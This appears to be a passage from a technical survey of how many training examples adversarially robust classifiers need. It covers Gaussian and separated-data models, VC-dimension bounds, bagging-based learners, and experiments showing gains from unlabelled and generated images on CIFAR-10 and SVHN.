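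For each subset, they trained networks against several perturbation sizes, including zero, and tested every network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. For each test perturbation size, they reported the highest test accuracy that any of these networks reached. This reduces the risk of blaming a shortage of data for low accuracy caused by poor tuning, but choosing the best network on the test images biases the reported accuracies slightly upward.

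On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off well before robust accuracy did, as expected if robustness needs a larger sample. CIFAR-10 was harder to interpret, because no method at the time got past 50% robust accuracy even against a mild adversary. Because the experiment used only subsets of the existing data, it also leaves open how much a larger CIFAR-10 would help.

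The Bernoulli model makes a more specific prediction: rounding should reduce the number of images needed on MNIST. To test it, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with a fixed filter that outputs two numbers for each pixel x,

max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε))

If ε is below 0.5, a black pixel that the adversary brightens by at most ε still gives zero in both. With this filter, networks reached good robust accuracy from far fewer images. At ε = 0.1, adding the filter without changing anything else in the network or its training gave nearly the best robustness known at the time.

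The original network could have learned such a filter, so the change only restricted the functions the network could represent. The benefit must come from needing less data or from easier training. On CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not close to binary, the filter made no clear difference.

This experiment supports the theory better than the accuracy curves do. Few explanations would predict that a particular filter reduces the data needed on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, whereas many would predict that more data helps.

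### Other norms and other kinds of noise

In the worked case, the adversary can change every coordinate by up to the same amount, and the noise is equal in every direction. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) drop both restrictions. Their adversary can add any vector from a convex, symmetric set, and the noise can have any covariance matrix, which the learner doesn't know.

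Let r be the distance between the two class centres after the best attack, measured in units of the noise. The adversarial Bayes risk is then Φ(−r/2). In the worked case, r is about 16. Dan and colleagues prove that the best possible excess over this minimum, for the hardest problem with a given r, is of order

e^(−r²/8) · d/n

up to lower-order terms in r. They also give an efficient algorithm that achieves this rate. It estimates the centre and the covariance matrix from the sample, computes the best attack against those estimates, and uses the classifier that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. Because it inverts the estimated covariance matrix, it needs more examples than dimensions. The formula therefore describes large samples, whereas the worked case has at most 56 examples in 10,000 dimensions.

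Dan and colleagues also found a flaw in the plain average. As the sample grows, its weights approach θ, which is optimal without an adversary but usually not with one. One of their simulations uses 50 dimensions, noise of 1 in each and ε = 0.1. The first coordinate of the centre is 1.1 and the other 49 are 0.1. The adversary can completely cancel the signal in those 49 coordinates, so the best robust classifier ignores them and has a robust risk of 15.9%. The plain average still uses them, and its robust risk is 19.9% even with unlimited data.

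Two problems with the same lowest standard risk can have very different lowest robust risks. Suppose d = 10,000, the noise is 1 and ε = 0.06. In one problem every coordinate of the centre is 0.06, and in the other the first coordinate is 6 and the rest are zero. Both centres have length 6, so the lowest standard risk is about one in a billion in each problem. The adversary can reduce the first centre to zero, which makes the robust risk 50%. In the second problem it can only reduce the 6 to 5.94, so the lowest robust risk is still about one in a billion.

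Dan and colleagues derive their lower bound by comparing robust learning with ordinary learning on classes that are closer together. The adversary can shift both classes toward each other, so a classifier's robust risk is at least its standard risk on the shifted classes. Robust learning is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning on those classes. For a Euclidean limit ε and noise of 1, the excess error is larger than in ordinary learning on the original classes by a factor of roughly e^(ε‖θ‖ − ε²/2), which is about 90 when ‖θ‖ = 5 and ε = 1. Depending on ε and ‖θ‖, the factor can range from a constant to an exponential function of the dimension.

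### Classes with a gap between them

Gaussian classes always overlap, while the image classes in standard datasets appear to be well separated. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) argue in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* that the Gaussian results may therefore be a poor guide to real tasks. In Dan and colleagues' rates, robust learning is slower because the lowest robust risk is higher than the lowest standard risk. That explanation does not apply when both risks are zero.

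Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that robust learning can need more samples than standard learning even when some linear classifier has zero robust risk. For every learning algorithm and every sample size n, there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected robust risk is at least a constant times d/n. On the same distribution, the linear classifier with the widest margin has an expected standard risk of at most a constant times 1/n. The number of examples needed for a given robust risk thus grows in proportion to the dimension d, while the number needed for the same standard risk does not. Schmidt and colleagues had asked whether gaps larger than √d are possible, and this one is of order d.

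The difficult distributions have classes that are only just far enough apart for zero robust risk to be possible. The earlier example, with minus inputs from 0 to 0.4 and plus inputs from 0.6 to 1, is a one-dimensional case. Without an adversary, any boundary inside the gap has zero risk. If the adversary can move inputs by 0.1, only a boundary at 0.5 has zero robust risk, and the learner can locate it only from examples near the edges of the gap. In d dimensions, the boundary can tilt in many directions, and the learner needs examples close to the edge for each of them.

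In the same example, suppose the nearest training examples from the two classes are at 0.37 and 0.61, and the learner puts the boundary midway, at 0.49. This boundary has a robust risk of 1.25% against moves of 0.1 but zero against moves of 0.05, because every boundary between 0.45 and 0.55 is perfectly robust to the smaller moves.

The general theorem supposes that after the adversary has moved the classes as close together as it can, a linear boundary still has a margin γ on each side. If Δ is the diameter of the region that the perturbed inputs occupy, the expected robust risk is at most of order

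Δ² / (γ²n)

This bound depends on the dimension only through Δ and γ. A simple algorithm that combines the perceptron with adversarial training achieves it. The algorithm goes through the training examples one at a time, finds the worst permitted perturbation of each, and adjusts the weights whenever the current classifier gets the perturbed example wrong.

The theorem is encouraging for image datasets but not conclusive, because the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between image classes do not imply that a linear boundary can separate the classes, let alone with a wide margin. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the upper bound to kernel classifiers, which are linear after a fixed transformation of the input, but the margin must then exist in the transformed space.

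They also contrast their lower bound with the distribution-free setting, where linear classifiers need about as many examples with an adversary as without one. A worst-case distribution is already so hard for ordinary learning that the adversary adds little difficulty. Robustness requires noticeably more examples only on distributions where ordinary learning is easy.

### Adversarial training with a growing sample

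Adversarial training may not find a good classifier even when a good algorithm exists. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) calculated the error of adversarially trained linear classifiers, including on two Gaussian classes. They let the number of examples and the dimension grow in a fixed ratio, which gives an exact error curve instead of a bound. In simulations with 200 dimensions, the measured errors closely matched the curves.

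Both standard and robust error fell as the number of examples per dimension rose, and robust error approached the adversarial Bayes risk. For attacks with a Euclidean limit, Taheri and colleagues prove that robust error converges to that minimum as the number of examples per dimension grows without bound. The theorem allows any perturbation size during training from zero up to the length of θ, which they set to 1. A training perturbation of zero is ordinary training, so adversarial training is unnecessary in the limit in this setting. If the noise is equal in all directions, this is because the weights that are best without an adversary are also best against a Euclidean one, as Bhagoji and colleagues had shown.

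With limited data, the best perturbation size for training was usually larger than the one the adversary used at test time, and the difference grew as the number of examples per dimension fell. Training with the test-time limit can therefore produce a less robust classifier than a small sample allows.

### From Gaussian classes to photographs

None of these theorems gives the number of photographs a network needs. In the Gaussian model, the learner only has to find one vector θ, and the lower bound averages over all possible values of θ. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the bound might not hold for real images if the noise σ is much smaller than the model assumes, or if the algorithm has prior knowledge that suits the centres that occur in practice, even if it would fail for most others. Convolutional layers build in some knowledge of this kind, and the MNIST filter adds more.

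The learner can also get information about θ from unlabelled inputs. Each one lies near θ or −θ, so the learner can estimate the direction between the centres from a large collection of them. Dan and colleagues note that later work used unlabelled data to reach high robust accuracy with no more labelled examples than ordinary learning needs.

The lower bound carries over to more complicated problems only if they contain the Gaussian problem as a special case. Photographs may not contain it, and the Bernoulli model shows that a single property of the data can change whether robustness needs more samples. The Gaussian model makes a shortage of data a plausible cause of the 50-point gap between training and test images on CIFAR-10. A poorly chosen learning rule could also be the cause, since in the worked case it raised robust risk from 0.9% to 85% on the same 18 examples.

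## Learning robustly from any distribution: how many samples suffice

The Gaussian results concern one family of distributions, whereas a PAC guarantee must hold for every distribution. The learner does know the hypothesis class H and every perturbation set. Let d be the VC dimension of H, n the number of training examples, and η the allowed excess over the lowest robust risk in H.

Without an adversary, the learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/η examples if some member of H makes no errors, and on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/η² in general. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that both rates also hold with an adversary, whatever the perturbation sets. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) also proves this for the first rate. The learners that achieve these rates take a vote among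 many hypotheses, because a single run of RERM can fail even on a class of VC dimension 1.

### When robust training error predicts robust risk

RERM works if, on a large enough sample, every hypothesis in H has nearly the same robust error on the training data as on fresh data. Statisticians call this property uniform convergence. The hypothesis with the fewest robust training errors then has close to the lowest robust risk in H.

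Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, adapted the VC dimension to this purpose. They replace each hypothesis with a corrupted version. It answers plus if the hypothesis answers plus on the whole perturbation set, minus if it answers minus on the whole set, and "always wrong" if the set contains both answers. The robust risk of a hypothesis equals the standard risk of its corrupted version. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set of labelled points on which the corrupted hypotheses can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If it equals v, RERM needs at most on the order of

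(v log(v/η) + log(1/δ)) / η²

examples.

Linear classifiers in p dimensions have a VC dimension of p + 1. Cullina and colleagues proved that their adversarial VC dimension is also p + 1 when the norm of the perturbation is bounded, which answered a question raised by Schmidt and colleagues. A linear classifier is robustly right on an example if the example lies on the correct side of the boundary, farther away than the adversary can move it. With suitably scaled weights, the signed distance to the boundary is a linear function of the weights and the offset. The adversary only raises the distance required for a correct classification, which does not let the class shatter larger sets. An adversary that can change one coordinate by any amount lowers the dimension to p, because only classifiers that ignore that coordinate are useful.

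Other classes become much more complex under attack. Suppose the inputs are points with whole-number coordinates, and each hypothesis labels one point plus and all others minus. The VC dimension is 1, since no hypothesis labels two points plus. If the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 1, a hypothesis errs on a minus example whenever its plus point is within reach. In two dimensions, hypotheses can already produce all four patterns of errors on the minus examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

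| Plus point of the hypothesis | Robust error on (−1, 1) | Robust error on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | no | no |

In p dimensions, the same construction gives an adversarial VC dimension of at least p.

According to *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019), early guarantees for robust learning all relied on uniform convergence. For example, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett proved uniform convergence for a surrogate of the robust loss using Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of some hypothesis in the class can follow a random sequence of plus and minus signs.

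Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved uniform convergence for perturbation sets with at most k inputs. Their first bound on the sample size was proportional to k log k, and Montasser cites a later one that grows only with log k. Counting error patterns for a class of VC dimension 1 shows where the logarithm comes from. The perturbation sets of n examples contain at most nk inputs in total, and the class can label N points in at most N + 1 ways, so it produces at most nk + 1 patterns of robust errors. All 2ⁿ patterns are therefore possible only if 2ⁿ ≤ nk + 1. The largest n that satisfies this is 13 for k = 1,000 and 24 for k = 1,000,000.

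The logarithm can still be large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move up or down by as many as 8 steps on an 8-bit scale, the image has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted alterations, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 12,600. The bound gives no guarantee when the perturbation set is infinite.

### A class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn

Proper learners, whose output must belong to H, do need a number of samples that depends on the size of the perturbation sets. Montasser and colleagues show this with a construction that works for any sample size. For 100 examples, it starts with 300 points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Every hypothesis labels all 300 points plus and labels only 100 weak spots minus, one in the perturbation set of each of 100 points. The class has one hypothesis for each choice of 100 points, and no two hypotheses share a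 weak spot.

The VC dimension is 1. Labeling two inputs in every possible way would require one hypothesis that labels both minus and another that labels only one of them minus. These two hypotheses would share a weak spot, which the construction does not allow.

Now suppose the distribution draws evenly from 200 of the 300 points, all labeled plus. The hypothesis whose weak spots surround the other 100 points has zero robust risk. A proper learner that has seen 100 examples can choose a hypothesis with no weak spots around them and so make no robust errors in training. But at least 200 points remain unseen, and the examples don't determine which of these the distribution uses. Each is in use with probability at least 1/2, so on average at least 50 of the 100 weak spots surround points in use. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 25%, although every hypothesis in the class has zero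 standard risk.

Montasser and colleagues then combine versions of this construction for every sample size into one class. Hypotheses built for one size fail on the points built for every other size, and the VC dimension remains 1. For every sample size and every proper learner, there is a distribution on which the learner has high robust risk even though some hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk. When each perturbation set contains at most k inputs, the same construction shows that proper learners sometimes need on the order of log k examples.

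An improper learner can succeed on the 300 points by taking the majority vote of any three hypotheses. At most one hypothesis errs on any input, so the vote is always right, as in the earlier example with three classifiers.

### The first learner for every VC class

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. Their learner runs RERM on every subset of the sample of a fixed size on the order of d. It then builds a majority vote with no robust errors on the training sample by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the inputs that the chosen hypotheses get wrong.

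The guarantee comes from compression. A few training examples determine the whole vote, so the rest serve as a test set, which the vote passes. The number of determining examples is on the order of d·d*, where d* is the dual VC dimension, the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every possible pattern of answers occurs on some input. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs d·d*/η examples.

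For linear classifiers, d* is proportional to d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10 that is 2,047, so the product d·d* is 20,470. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe some later work that got bounds nearly linear in d by relaxing the goal. The learner then only has to do as well against the real adversary as the best hypothesis does against one that can move inputs slightly farther.

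### Voting over subsamples

Montasser, and independently Hanneke and Shaeiri, eliminated the factor d* with a much simpler learner. Both use bagging, an old technique that trains a classifier on each of many random subsamples and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri toss a coin for each training example to decide whether it goes into a subsample. Their learner runs RERM on each of the 2ⁿ possible subsamples and labels an input by a majority vote of the resulting hypotheses. Montasser draws the subsamples with replacement.

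If some member of H has zero robust risk, these methods reach a robust risk of η with probability at least 1 − δ from on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / η

examples. The perturbation sets do not appear in this bound, so they can be infinite and have any shape. No bound that holds for all perturbation sets can be lower by more than a constant factor, because one possible adversary cannot change anything, and ordinary learning already needs this many examples.

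### Why the vote makes at most 60d errors

The central step in Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof is a simple counting argument. It starts with n training examples on which some hypothesis in H makes no robust errors. For each example, we train the vote on the other n − 1 and check whether the adversary can fool it on the one left out. The adversary can do so for at most 60d of the examples, however large n is.

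For each failure i, fix one alteration zᵢ of the removed example that the vote gets wrong. The proof uses two facts about it:

- A hypothesis trained on a subsample that contains example i labels zᵢ correctly, because it makes no robust errors on its own subsample.
- Of the hypotheses trained on subsamples without example i, at least half label zᵢ wrongly, because their vote is wrong.

Half of all subsamples omit example i, so at least a quarter of the 2ⁿ hypotheses err on zᵢ.

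The first counting step finds many hypotheses with many errors. On average, a hypothesis errs on at least q/4 of the q alterations. If fewer than 1/16 of the hypotheses erred on q/5 or more alterations, the average would be below

(1/16) · q + (15/16) · (q/5) = q/4

which is a contradiction. So at least 1/16 of the hypotheses err on at least q/5 of the alterations.

The second step shows that these hypotheses come from too few subsamples if q is large. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs, for q ≥ d. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2ⁿ / (16 · (eq/d)^d) subsamples. But a hypothesis can err on zᵢ only if its subsample omits example i. All the subsamples behind this pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(n − q/5) such subsamples.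 Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with q, while the right side grows only as a power of q. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so 60 failures are impossible. The inequality is also false at q = 60d for every larger d.

A new example has the same distribution as one removed from the sample, so the expected robust risk of a vote trained on n − 1 examples is at most 60d/n. For a class of VC dimension 10, about 60,000 examples bring this bound down to 1%. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train one vote on the first quarter of the sample, another on that quarter plus one more example, and so on up to nearly the whole sample. The final classifier is the majority of these votes.

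### Why one hypothesis fails where the vote succeeds

Each hypothesis in the vote can be easy to fool. In the class with 300 points, each hypothesis has 100 weak spots. But different hypotheses have weak spots in different places, and the adversary has to choose one input that fools at least half of the hypotheses.

Montasser describes the difference as a change in the order of two operations. For a single RERM hypothesis, the adversary picks the worst alteration against that hypothesis, and the expected robust risk then averages the result over training samples. For a vote, the averaging comes first. Each alteration has a share of training samples whose hypothesis errs on it, and the adversary picks the alteration with the largest share. The expected robust risk of a single hypothesis can stay large at any sample size, while the largest share falls roughly as d/n.

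The second quantity falls because the worst alteration depends on the test input but not on any one hypothesis, so the adversary in effect follows a fixed rule for altering inputs. Labelling inputs altered by a fixed rule is an ordinary learning problem with a VC dimension of at most d. RERM makes no errors on the altered training examples, so the ordinary bounds apply. This argument fails when the adversary attacks a single hypothesis, because its rule then changes with the training sample.

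If RERM chooses the same hypothesis on most subsamples, the vote gives the same predictions as that hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is not robust on r of the training examples. RERM can choose it only on subsamples that omit all r, which are a fraction 2⁻ʳ of the total, so it can do this for half of all subsamples only if r is at most 1. An average subsample contains half the training examples, so the hypothesis is also robust on nearly all the examples that RERM did not use to choose it.

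### When every hypothesis makes some robust errors

Let R* be the lowest robust risk in H. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk of their learner is at most

R* + C · [ √(R* · (d + log(1/δ)) / n) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n ]

for some constant C. On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/η² examples are therefore always enough, and a small R* reduces the number. For example, suppose (d + log(1/δ))/n is 0.0001. If we ignore C, the excess over R* is 0.01 percentage points when R* is 0, 0.11 points when it is 1%, and 0.51 points when it is 25%. Montasser gets a slightly weaker bound for this case, with an extra factor of log² n on d/n inside a square root.

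A simple majority vote can double the risk, because if half of the hypotheses err on an input, their average error there is one half but the vote's error can be one. This does no harm when the risk is zero, but it can turn a risk of 20% into 40%. Instead of taking a simple majority vote, Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore record the share of hypotheses that predict plus on each input, and use a separate third of the training data to choose how large that share must be for the learner to predict plus.

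The proof also changes, because hypotheses now make robust errors on their own subsamples. Coin tosses decide which examples a subsample omits. These tosses act as random signs, so Rademacher complexity bounds how many more errors the hypotheses make on omitted examples than on retained ones.

### How many runs of RERM the vote needs

Running RERM on all 2ⁿ subsamples is infeasible, but in Montasser's version a random selection of about d* + log(1/δ) of them is enough, up to a constant factor. The dual VC dimension d* now affects the number of runs but no longer the number of examples. The 2019 learner needed on the order of n^d runs and combined them sequentially by boosting. The new runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

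In ordinary learning, a vote of three hypotheses achieves the best rate. Montasser proves that robust learning sometimes needs many more. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which any learner that calls RERM fewer than d* times can have a robust risk above 20% with probability at least 1/3. For these classes, 2,046 calls are not enough when d = 10. The theorem assumes that the learner learns about the class only through the hypotheses that RERM returns.

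In the smallest case, d = 1 and d* = 3. The adversary can fool nearly all hypotheses, but no permitted alteration fools two at once. Suppose RERM has returned hypotheses 1 and 2. The adversary can turn plus examples into an input a that fools only hypothesis 1, and minus examples into an input b that fools only hypothesis 2.

| Input | Correct label | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Any other hypothesis |
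|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | plus | minus | plus | plus |
| b | minus | minus | plus | minus |

The two returned hypotheses give the same answers on a as on b, so the learner has to guess which input is which. More training examples don't help, because the construction has so many separate regions that a test example almost always comes from a region with no training examples. A third hypothesis would solve the problem, since the majority vote of any three is right on both inputs.

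### How this fits with the Gaussian gap

Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning in p dimensions can need about √p times as many examples as ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness does not increase the number of examples needed when the guarantee covers all distributions. Both results hold because the second compares the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest one for ordinary learning, and the two can differ.

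Linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of 10,001. For the hardest distributions, reaching 1% standard risk takes on the order of a million examples, even without an adversary. The worked Gaussian case takes one example for ordinary learning and 18 for robust learning. Requiring robustness makes the Gaussian task harder, but it still takes far fewer examples than the worst case.

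Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed separated distributions on which requiring robustness removes nearly all of the advantage of separation. Their lower bound on robust risk is of order p/n, which is also the worst-case rate for linear classifiers with or without an adversary.

The new theorems therefore neither explain the robust generalization gap on CIFAR-10 nor imply that it should disappear. With 50,000 training images, the bound of 60d/n is below 100% only if the VC dimension d is at most 833, and networks with millions of parameters typically have a far larger one. The theorems also assume exact RERM, which adversarial training only approximates. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining networks that were adversarially trained on different subsamples, but leave open whether this would improve robustness on new images.

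### The lowest robust risk in the class still limits the result

All these guarantees are relative to R*. An improper learner can sometimes do better than R*, as the vote of three classifiers did, but never better than the adversarial Bayes risk, which is 10% in the first toy problem.

A class can therefore be easy to learn robustly because even its best classifier has a high robust risk. In an example from Montasser and colleagues, the adversary can replace any input with any other, and H contains every possible classifier. The VC dimension is infinite, so ordinary learning is impossible. Yet robust learning is easy, because a constant classifier is optimal against this adversary, and the learner only has to choose between always plus and always minus. If both labels are equally common, even the best classifier has a robust risk of 50%.

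### One flipped bit under the error-region convention

The positive results depend on the original-label convention, under which every permitted alteration of a training example keeps that example's label. Under the error-region convention, the learner may not be able to determine the correct labels of those alterations from the sample.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proves that this makes distribution-free robust learning impossible for almost every class of rules on strings of bits, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. Learning here means reaching a low robust risk from a number of examples that grows at most polynomially with the length of the string. The only exceptions are classes with a single rule or with two rules that disagree on every input. The result holds even for improper learners with unlimited computing power.

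In their simplest example, the true rule labels each input by either its first bit or its second bit. The two bits are always equal in the distribution, so the rules agree on every training example and no sample can distinguish them. If the adversary flips the first bit, the rules disagree. Any classifier is then wrong on the altered input under one of the rules, so its robust risk is at least 50% for at least one of them.

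The source of error in this problem is different under the original-label convention. Suppose the two equal bits are 00 or 11 with equal probability. The adversary can turn either pair into 01, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least 50%. Each of the two rules has a robust risk of 100%, so a learner that always answers plus does better than both. This error comes from the distribution and the hypothesis class, whereas under the error-region convention the true rule has zero robust risk and the error comes entirely from information missing from the sample.

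A million examples can be too few for robust learning even when the inputs are uniformly random bit strings. Gourdeau and colleagues also study this case, using the rules from Diochnos and colleagues, which label a string plus if all the bits in some list are 1 and minus otherwise. Suppose two such rules each use 40 bits of a 100-bit string and have no bits in common. A million training examples will almost certainly all be minus under both rules. But an adversary who can flip 20 bits can change more than half of all strings so that they satisfy the second rule and not the first. The learner cannot tell from the examples which rule is true, so its expected robust risk is at least about 25%.

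In general, these rules cannot be learned robustly from polynomially many examples if the number of bits the adversary can flip grows faster than the logarithm of the string length. Otherwise, the standard algorithm for these rules learns them robustly. If the true rule is short, the sample contains enough plus examples to identify it exactly, and if it is long, the adversary can rarely reach a string that satisfies it. An adversary can therefore prevent learning with far fewer flips than Diochnos and colleagues needed to raise an existing error of 1% to 50%, which was on the order of √n for strings of n bits.

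A learner that can ask for the correct label of any string it chooses avoids the problem. The string of all 1s satisfies every rule of this kind, and the learner asks about each string made by changing just one of those 1s to 0. The label changes exactly when that bit is on the list, so 100 questions fully determine a rule on 100 bits.

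## What more data has done for image classifiers

If a shortage of samples causes much of the robust error on CIFAR-10, training on more images should reduce that error. Since 2019, researchers have tried this with up to 300 million extra images. Robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 rose from 47% in 2018 to 74% in 2024, even though the later figure was measured with a stronger attack. The networks also grew over this period and took far more computation to train, so the rise alone doesn't show how much the extra images contributed.

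### Why the extra images need no labels

An attacked classifier can fail in two ways. Either it already mislabels the original input, or the adversary can change its prediction. Therefore

robust risk ≤ standard risk + P[ h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x) ]

The last term does not involve the correct label, so a learner can estimate and reduce it with unlabelled inputs. It is the larger of the two in practice. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) cites an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87% accuracy on clean images and 46% under attack. Its standard risk is 13%, and changed predictions account for the other 41 points of robust error. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses a similar split to argue that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary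 learning.

In the Gaussian model, unlabelled inputs close the gap between the two completely, up to constant factors. Uesato's group proved this at the same time as Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Both used self-training, which has three steps:

1. Average the labelled examples, each multiplied by its label, to get the weights of a first classifier.
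2. Use this classifier to guess the labels of the unlabelled inputs.
3. Average the unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label, to get the final weights.

In the worked case with 10,000 dimensions, a classifier trained on one example has a standard risk of 0.3% but a robust risk of nearly 100%. If it labels 56 new inputs, all 56 labels will usually be right, and averaging these newly labelled examples then gives the same robust risk as 56 examples that came with labels, about 0.9%. In general, Uesato and colleagues prove that one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust risk of 1%.

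Wrong guesses slow the learner down, but more inputs can make up for them. If 20% of the guesses are wrong, they cancel another 20% that are right, so the average approaches 0.6θ instead of θ. The noise still averages out, and using about 2.8 times as many inputs compensates for the weaker signal. Carmon and colleagues allow the first classifier to err on up to a third of inputs. Their proof then requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as it would labelled examples, though constants in such proofs are rarely tight.

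Carmon and colleagues find that if half of the unlabelled collection is pure noise, the learner needs about twice as many relevant inputs as it would without the noise, and therefore a collection about four times as large.

The theorems also assume that the unlabelled inputs are new. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for training that rewards consistent predictions. They note that this kind of training usually replaces the unlabelled inputs with altered copies of the labelled images. These copies are not independent samples, so the theorem doesn't establish how much they help.

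### Half a million unlabelled photographs

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to find more pictures like those in CIFAR-10 and took the best 50,000 for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that were close to a test image. They used an ordinary network to predict the labels, then trained a second network of the same design on all 550,000 images, using TRADES.

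Accuracy under their strongest attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier TRADES network, and accuracy on clean images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. They attribute the gain under attack to the unlabelled data. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, so extra images improve robustness only if the training method is designed for it.

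A later test, AutoAttack, gave Carmon and colleagues' network a score lower than 62.5%. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank robust classifiers. *Initial Query*, a web page that reproduces an older version of the leaderboard, lists the network at 59.53%.

Their experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, measured how much extra images help with and without their true labels. SVHN has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 extra ones. Training on the core images alone gave 75.3% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. Adding the extra images with guessed labels raised accuracy to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

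Uesato and colleagues got a similar result from very few labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the best existing method reached 32.5% accuracy under attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images from the same dataset raised this to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% they got using all the labels. Even when they deliberately made half of the guessed labels wrong, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

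These experiments are good evidence that 50,000 images were too few for the training methods of the time. On SVHN in particular, only the images changed, not the network or the training method.

The benefit of adding images shrank quickly, however. Carmon and colleagues got about half their gain from the first 100,000 unlabelled images and the other half from the next 400,000. Uesato and colleagues saw accuracy under a strong attack fall when they added more.

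| Extra images | Layers in the network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 34 | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 34 | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 49.0% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 55.0% |
| 200,000 | 106 | 56.3% |

They blame the fall at 500,000 on images that don't belong to any of the ten classes. But they noticed that the networks now had low robust accuracy even on their own training images, which more data cannot fix. With 200,000 extra images, deeper networks were more robust than the 34-layer one. Carmon and colleagues did gain from 500,000 images with a shallower but wider network, so the fall is not a general limit. They also warn that tuning difficulties obscured the trend in their results. Of the four sources of error, the extra data had reduced the share due to the limited sample enough for the hypothesis class and imperfect computation to matter.

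### Robust overfitting

The shortage of data also shows in how networks overfit during adversarial training on only the original 50,000 images. In ordinary training, large networks can usually continue long after they fit the training data without losing much test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust test error reaches its minimum soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. It then rises for the rest of training, while robust error on the training images continues to fall.

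This effect, called robust overfitting, lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several percentage points, and Rice and colleagues also found it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The simplest remedy is early stopping: keeping the version of the network that does best on held-out images under attack. With early stopping alone, plain adversarial training matched nearly all the improvements proposed after it. Stronger data augmentation and penalties on large weights did not clearly beat early stopping, but extra unlabelled images did.

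Early stopping reduces the error by leaving the optimization incomplete, as one would expect if later training fits peculiarities of a small sample. Robust overfitting also makes the robust generalization gap depend on when training stops, so a gap measured at the end of a long run overstates the error that the small sample makes unavoidable.

### Generated images

The supply of suitable photographs is limited, so later groups used generative models to make more images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) added 100 million artificial images. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reproduces entries from RobustBench, lists the best network from that paper at 66.10%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69% with up to 50 million images from a newer type of generator. *Adversarial Robustness Limits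 via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports this figure and raises the record to 73.71%.

| Work | Extra images | Network | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | up to 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
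| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic design. A WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters.

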